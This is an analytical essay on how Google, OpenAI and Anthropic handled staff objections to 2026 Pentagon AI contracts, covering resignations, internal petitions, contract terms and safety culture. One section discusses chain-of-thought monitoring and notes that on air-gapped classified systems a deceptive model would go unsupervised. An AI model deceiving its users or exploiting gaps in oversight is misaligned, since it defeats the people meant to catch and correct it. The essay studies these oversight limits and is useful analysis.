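The comparison with nuclear power is limited because everyone at a power station agrees that a meltdown is an accident, while people at an AI company can disagree about whether a military strike was right. Objecting to or accepting a military customer therefore does not by itself show whether a company has a good safety culture. But objections to defense work go through the same managers and channels as other warnings, so how a company handles them is some evidence of how it would handle a warning about a dangerous model. Some objections are also about safety in the narrow sense, such as whether current models are reliable enough for weapons.

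### Who resigned in 2026

Five people at OpenAI and Google publicly connected their resignations to military work.

| Person | Job | Departure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Robotics hardware and operations, OpenAI | Announced March 7 | OpenAI announced its DoD agreement before defining the limits |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | June 9 | Google accepted the DoD's terms without binding limits |
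| René Mayrhofer | Director for Android platform security, Google | Notice period from mid-June to August | The DoD agreement, and Google's retreat from its climate goals |
| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | October | Oversight of military and classified uses was inadequate |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | October 20 | Military contracts with the United States and Israel |

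Kalinowski did not oppose military work in general. She said AI "has an important role in national security", but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that she also wrote that the announcement was rushed. Of the five complaints, hers is closest to one a nuclear engineer might make, because it concerned the order in which the company did things.

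OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company also corrected reports that Kalinowski had led all its robotics work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

Mayrhofer sent colleagues a letter entitled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". According to Collins, Mayrhofer argued in it that what the current government considers a lawful purpose had repeatedly broken international law.

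Liguori had the broadest objections, and Google could have changed its DoD contract completely without satisfying her. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and began to doubt the company when she learned of its cloud contract with Israel. The day after Google's DoD agreement became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and vacation. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she also called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea".

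These accounts come from people who left, who have reason to present their departures as principled and their former employer as worse than it was. People who were content with the agreements had no reason to write about them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) relays a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but the BBC gave no total. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles and gives employees channels for raising concerns.

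### Turner's attempt to stop Google's agreement

Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is the most detailed account of how Google handled an objection. Turner, a safety researcher, began pressing Google in January to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies, after federal officers shot two people dead. When the DoD threatened Anthropic in late February, he shifted to trying to keep Google from accepting the same terms.

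He reasoned that Google would ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few people it couldn't replace. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. On March 9, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although Google had said nothing.

Turner used vacation days to write 25 pages of contract terms. The terms would have prohibited uses such as autonomous targeting without human control and allowed others, such as missile defense. A seven-member body, appointed by the chief scientist and including two people from Google's cloud business, would have reviewed contracts and could have delayed each by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled the body, but AI staff would have learned of it from a yearly report.

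Dean had lunch with Turner on March 17 but didn't take up the suggestion that he lead this body. On April 1 Turner sent the terms directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate them. They referred Turner to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed later that month without giving Turner an answer, and Turner learned of the signing from a group chat.

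Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to resign. He guesses that Dean never made the threat because the final terms contained no binding limits. That inference is weak, since Dean might have made the threat and failed, and Turner agrees that the DoD would have rejected his terms. Turner's evidence about the process is stronger. He names dates and people, and he mostly describes Google not replying, which Google could easily disprove if it had replied.

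### Do objectors take their influence with them?

Turner's departure removed an effective organizer. By his count, he was responsible for eight of the 18 Google DeepMind signatures on the court brief, in addition to the petition. Kirsch had also argued, in the essay "Trust is not Governance", that Google needed stronger oversight. If the people most willing to object keep leaving, those who remain will object less, even if nobody changes their mind.

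At Stanford in 1969, people moved the other way. The university banned classified research, and staff who wanted to continue it left for SRI. In both cases, people moved to an institution that suited them, and the institutions they left became more uniform.

But five resignations are few, and AI researchers often change jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Noam Shazeer, a prominent Google researcher, was leaving for a second time, and did not mention military work as the cause. In August Dean left Google and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes a laboratory with several other problems. Turner thinks Dean honored the 2018 pledge by leaving, but acknowledges that no public information connects the departure to the DoD agreement, so Dean's departure shouldn't count as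 a sixth resignation over military work.

Leaving can also increase a person's influence. Turner refused to talk to the press while he worked at Google. After he left, he published his contract terms for other companies to use. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left the United States in the 1980s because he disapproved of military funding for AI. He later joined Google, and resigned in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He gained a larger public audience, but Google lost an internal critic.

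Older surveys suggest that most AI researchers would not leave over military work as such. In 2019, most American AI professionals surveyed by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were positive or neutral about working with the DoD. The same year, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers and found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less to other military uses, especially logistics. Both surveys came before the current contracts and the war in Iran, so they are poor evidence of what staff think now, but they help explain why Kalinowski, Turner and Anthropic all objected to particular uses rather than to the military as a customer.

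### Do staff learn that speaking up works?

In 2018 Google's staff learned that protest could change a company decision when Google dropped Project Maven after about 4,000 of them signed a petition. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a former employee who had resigned over Maven and said that Google then shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. If that account is right, the protest succeeded but left staff with fewer ways to organize another.

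The 2026 protest was smaller. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that hundreds of AI researchers signed a letter asking Google CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The total reached about 1,000 after Google signed a deal. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

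Google never announced the agreement internally. A DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously to Fortune, said that many colleagues didn't know about the agreement or the letter, and that layoffs and automation had reduced employees' leverage. This account matters as evidence because the researcher stayed at DeepMind and still agrees with much of what Turner describes. Fewer people may have signed because fewer objected or because fewer knew.

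Senior managers had told Turner throughout March that Google wouldn't accept "all lawful use" terms, and they may have believed it. But staff who heard this and then read about the agreement in the press have less reason to trust later reassurances, including those about a model's safety.

DeepMind's UK workers have since turned to a more formal channel, voting in May to seek union recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Their demands included better protection for whistleblowers and a right to abstain from work that violates their moral beliefs, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*. Either would improve safety culture, whatever Google decides about the military, because staff could also use it to resist other kinds of dangerous work.

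Some evidence points the other way. Hassabis answered a direct message from a much more junior researcher and asked for a review. Turner says colleagues ignored him, but he doesn't describe managers punishing him. Google also withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner counts this in Google's favor, but points out that such a review can't work when the company doesn't know what its model will be used for.

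After OpenAI staff criticized the DoD agreement and customers boycotted ChatGPT, Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company renegotiated parts of it. Staff may have learned that speaking up works, or that it works only when customers are angry too.

### Can safety staff see failures in classified use?

Safety researchers improve a model partly by studying what goes wrong when people use it, but when the use is classified, they may never find out. When Amodei was asked about the strike on the Iranian school, he didn't know whether Claude had played any part.

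Turner is concerned about the monitoring of a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. This reasoning can reveal that a model is trying to deceive its users, and Google DeepMind's safety framework discusses monitoring it. But Google also offers Gemini for secret and top secret work on "air-gapped" systems, which have no outside connection. Google's staff can't read the model's reasoning there, and Turner doubts that the military has people trained to do so. A deceptive model would then have the least supervision where it could do the most harm.

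Turner is partly guessing about how the DoD has installed Gemini. The DoD could also train its own monitors, perhaps with help from the government's AI testing center, and companies could send staff with security clearances. OpenAI's agreement already allows its engineers to work alongside military units. Most faults will also show up in the public versions, which millions of people use every day. The faults most likely to stay hidden are those that appear only in military tasks, such as errors in ranking targets.

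This problem remains whichever side wins the argument over terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the DoD asked Claude even when its two exclusions were in force. Contract limits restrict what a customer may do, but a supplier that can't monitor the customer has to trust it to comply. A company that wants to learn from failures would need to ask for something else, such as incident reports or cleared safety staff on site. Neither side has made that the center of the dispute.

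### Who controls the model's refusals?

Google's agreement says that the DoD "should not" use its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people don't adequately supervise. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that this places no enforceable obligation on the DoD. He also read the agreement as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. The BBC's description of the agreement as limiting these uses and Turner's description of it as having no restrictions can therefore both be accurate, since the agreement includes limits that aren't binding.

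Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said that on the available evidence Google's terms were "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock was more cautious because OpenAI has published less of its contract, and other clauses could undermine its assurances.

Terms like Google's could affect safety staff directly. A large part of their work is training models to refuse dangerous requests, and a clause that lets one customer have those refusals removed turns a safety decision into a contractual obligation. Staff may reasonably worry that other customers will get similar terms.

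The military can fairly reply that ordinary safeguards can get in the way of legitimate military work. A model that refuses to discuss explosives is little use to a bomb disposal team. Adjusting a model for the military need not damage safety culture if safety staff make the changes themselves, test the result and can object to a particular change. On Bullock's reading, Google's staff could make and test the changes but could not enforce an objection.

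### What did Anthropic's punishment teach other companies?

Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the government could punish Anthropic, it could make the same threat in every later negotiation with Google. He suggested that Google file its own court brief. Microsoft filed one, but Google didn't. By May, Google could argue that refusing the DoD's language carried serious legal and business risks, as Nolan reported, and that its competitors had already accepted that language.

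The DoD's threat against Anthropic probably made Google less likely to refuse, but it can't fully explain Google's decision. Google had dropped its list of forbidden uses a year before the threat, and according to reports that Turner cited in February, it had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified military work.

More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI signed the March 9 brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They warned that punishing a leading AI company would harm American competitiveness (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). Turner quotes a New York Times report that the signatures, along with memories of Maven, made some officials reluctant to rely on Google. He takes this as a sign that the campaign gained time. An executive who wanted military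 contracts could instead conclude that employees' public statements lose business.

Fear may have spread beyond the companies. At a conference in Paris in late February, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, agreed to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI against the government's threats. The association also promised to poll its members, but neither the statement nor the poll happened. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason. The association's director gave him other reasons, including that Anthropic had already made its own statement. The academics involved may also have been too busy to follow through.

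### Did refusing strengthen Anthropic?

The dispute may have made Anthropic's commitments easier for its staff to believe. Turner argues that when people sign a pledge and then stay silent as their company acts against it, nobody will believe their next commitment. The same reasoning suggests that staff should find it easier to believe a company that keeps a promise when doing so is expensive. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep its two exclusions, and employees of its competitors publicly took its side.

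But outside admiration for Anthropic doesn't show that its staff trust it. Some may have opposed any military work and disliked the agreements the company had signed, while others may have thought the refusal reckless. Neither group had much reason to speak publicly while the company was in court.

In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The Next Web reported in November that critics who called the company unsafe had cited this decision. The timing alone is not evidence that the DoD's pressure caused the change. But staff saw the company keep one commitment and drop another within weeks, which makes the refusal weaker evidence that it generally keeps its promises.

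### The argument for taking part

Hassabis has made the best-known case for staying involved. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he secured a promise that its technology would not go to military or intelligence uses. He later tried to put DeepMind under a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis concluded that a board might fail in a crisis anyway, and that it was better to build trust and have a seat "at the table" when a safety question came up. He also argues that AI companies need to work with democratic governments so that democratic values prevail.

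On this view, the DoD will use AI whoever supplies it, and companies that refuse leave the work to others that care less about the risks. The second claim has some support, since xAI accepted the DoD's terms and Turner admits that xAI would have supplied the military even if Google had refused. Safety staff at a company that works with the DoD can test models on military tasks, warn officials about weaknesses and object to bad uses from the inside.

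Turner replies that Hassabis took part in negotiating every contract, and the classified agreement still contained no binding concession. He asks "What steering?" of colleagues who stayed to steer. Google's terms were already weaker than OpenAI's, so there wasn't much worse for Hassabis to prevent, though he may have prevented something that outsiders would never see.

A related objection is that companies could justify almost anything by arguing that a less careful supplier would otherwise do it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people invoke an arms race with China to discard established safety frameworks for military technology, and that this harms both safety and security. Turner adds that someone can think the United States needs autonomous weapons and still support limits on which uses a company supplies.

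Anthropic is the strongest example of a company influencing military use by taking part, since the DoD accepted its two exclusions for about two years. Anthropic lost that influence when the DoD decided it wanted a supplier without limits, and by then other companies were available. So taking part can shape military use, but probably only while the supplier is hard to replace and willing to leave. Google was in a better position than most to meet both conditions, but it didn't use that position in April.

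Refusal also had a downside, because the DoD went from a supplier with two firm exclusions to several whose limits are weaker or unclear. This is a weaker argument for taking part than it first appears, since Anthropic could have remained a supplier only by dropping those exclusions.

### What evidence would settle it?

Companies already hold most of the relevant information, and some of it could be published without revealing secrets:

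- **Anonymous staff surveys**, repeated with the same questions at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking whether people had raised a concern, received an answer and seen anything change. Results from before February 2026 would be especially useful.
- **Departures by team and reason**, so that resignations over military work could be compared with ordinary turnover, and losses among safety staff with losses elsewhere.
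- **Contract reviews**, meaning how many military projects each company had assessed, altered or refused, and whether managers had overruled the reviewers. Google's drone bid would then be one case among many.
- **Incident reports from classified systems**, or at least a count of how many reached the developer's safety staff and led to a change in a model.

If safety staff at companies that accepted the DoD's terms were getting projects changed and receiving incident reports, Hassabis would have the better argument, even if some objectors had left. Turner would have the better argument if safety reviews rarely changed anything and fewer staff raised concerns each year. Trust might have fallen at Anthropic too, so its surveys would help separate the effect of refusing the terms from the effect of working in an industry where people are afraid.

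The last item is the hardest to obtain because the DoD controls it. It is also the closest to what the IAEA's experts asked for after Chernobyl, and a supplier could request it in a contract without forbidding the military from doing anything.
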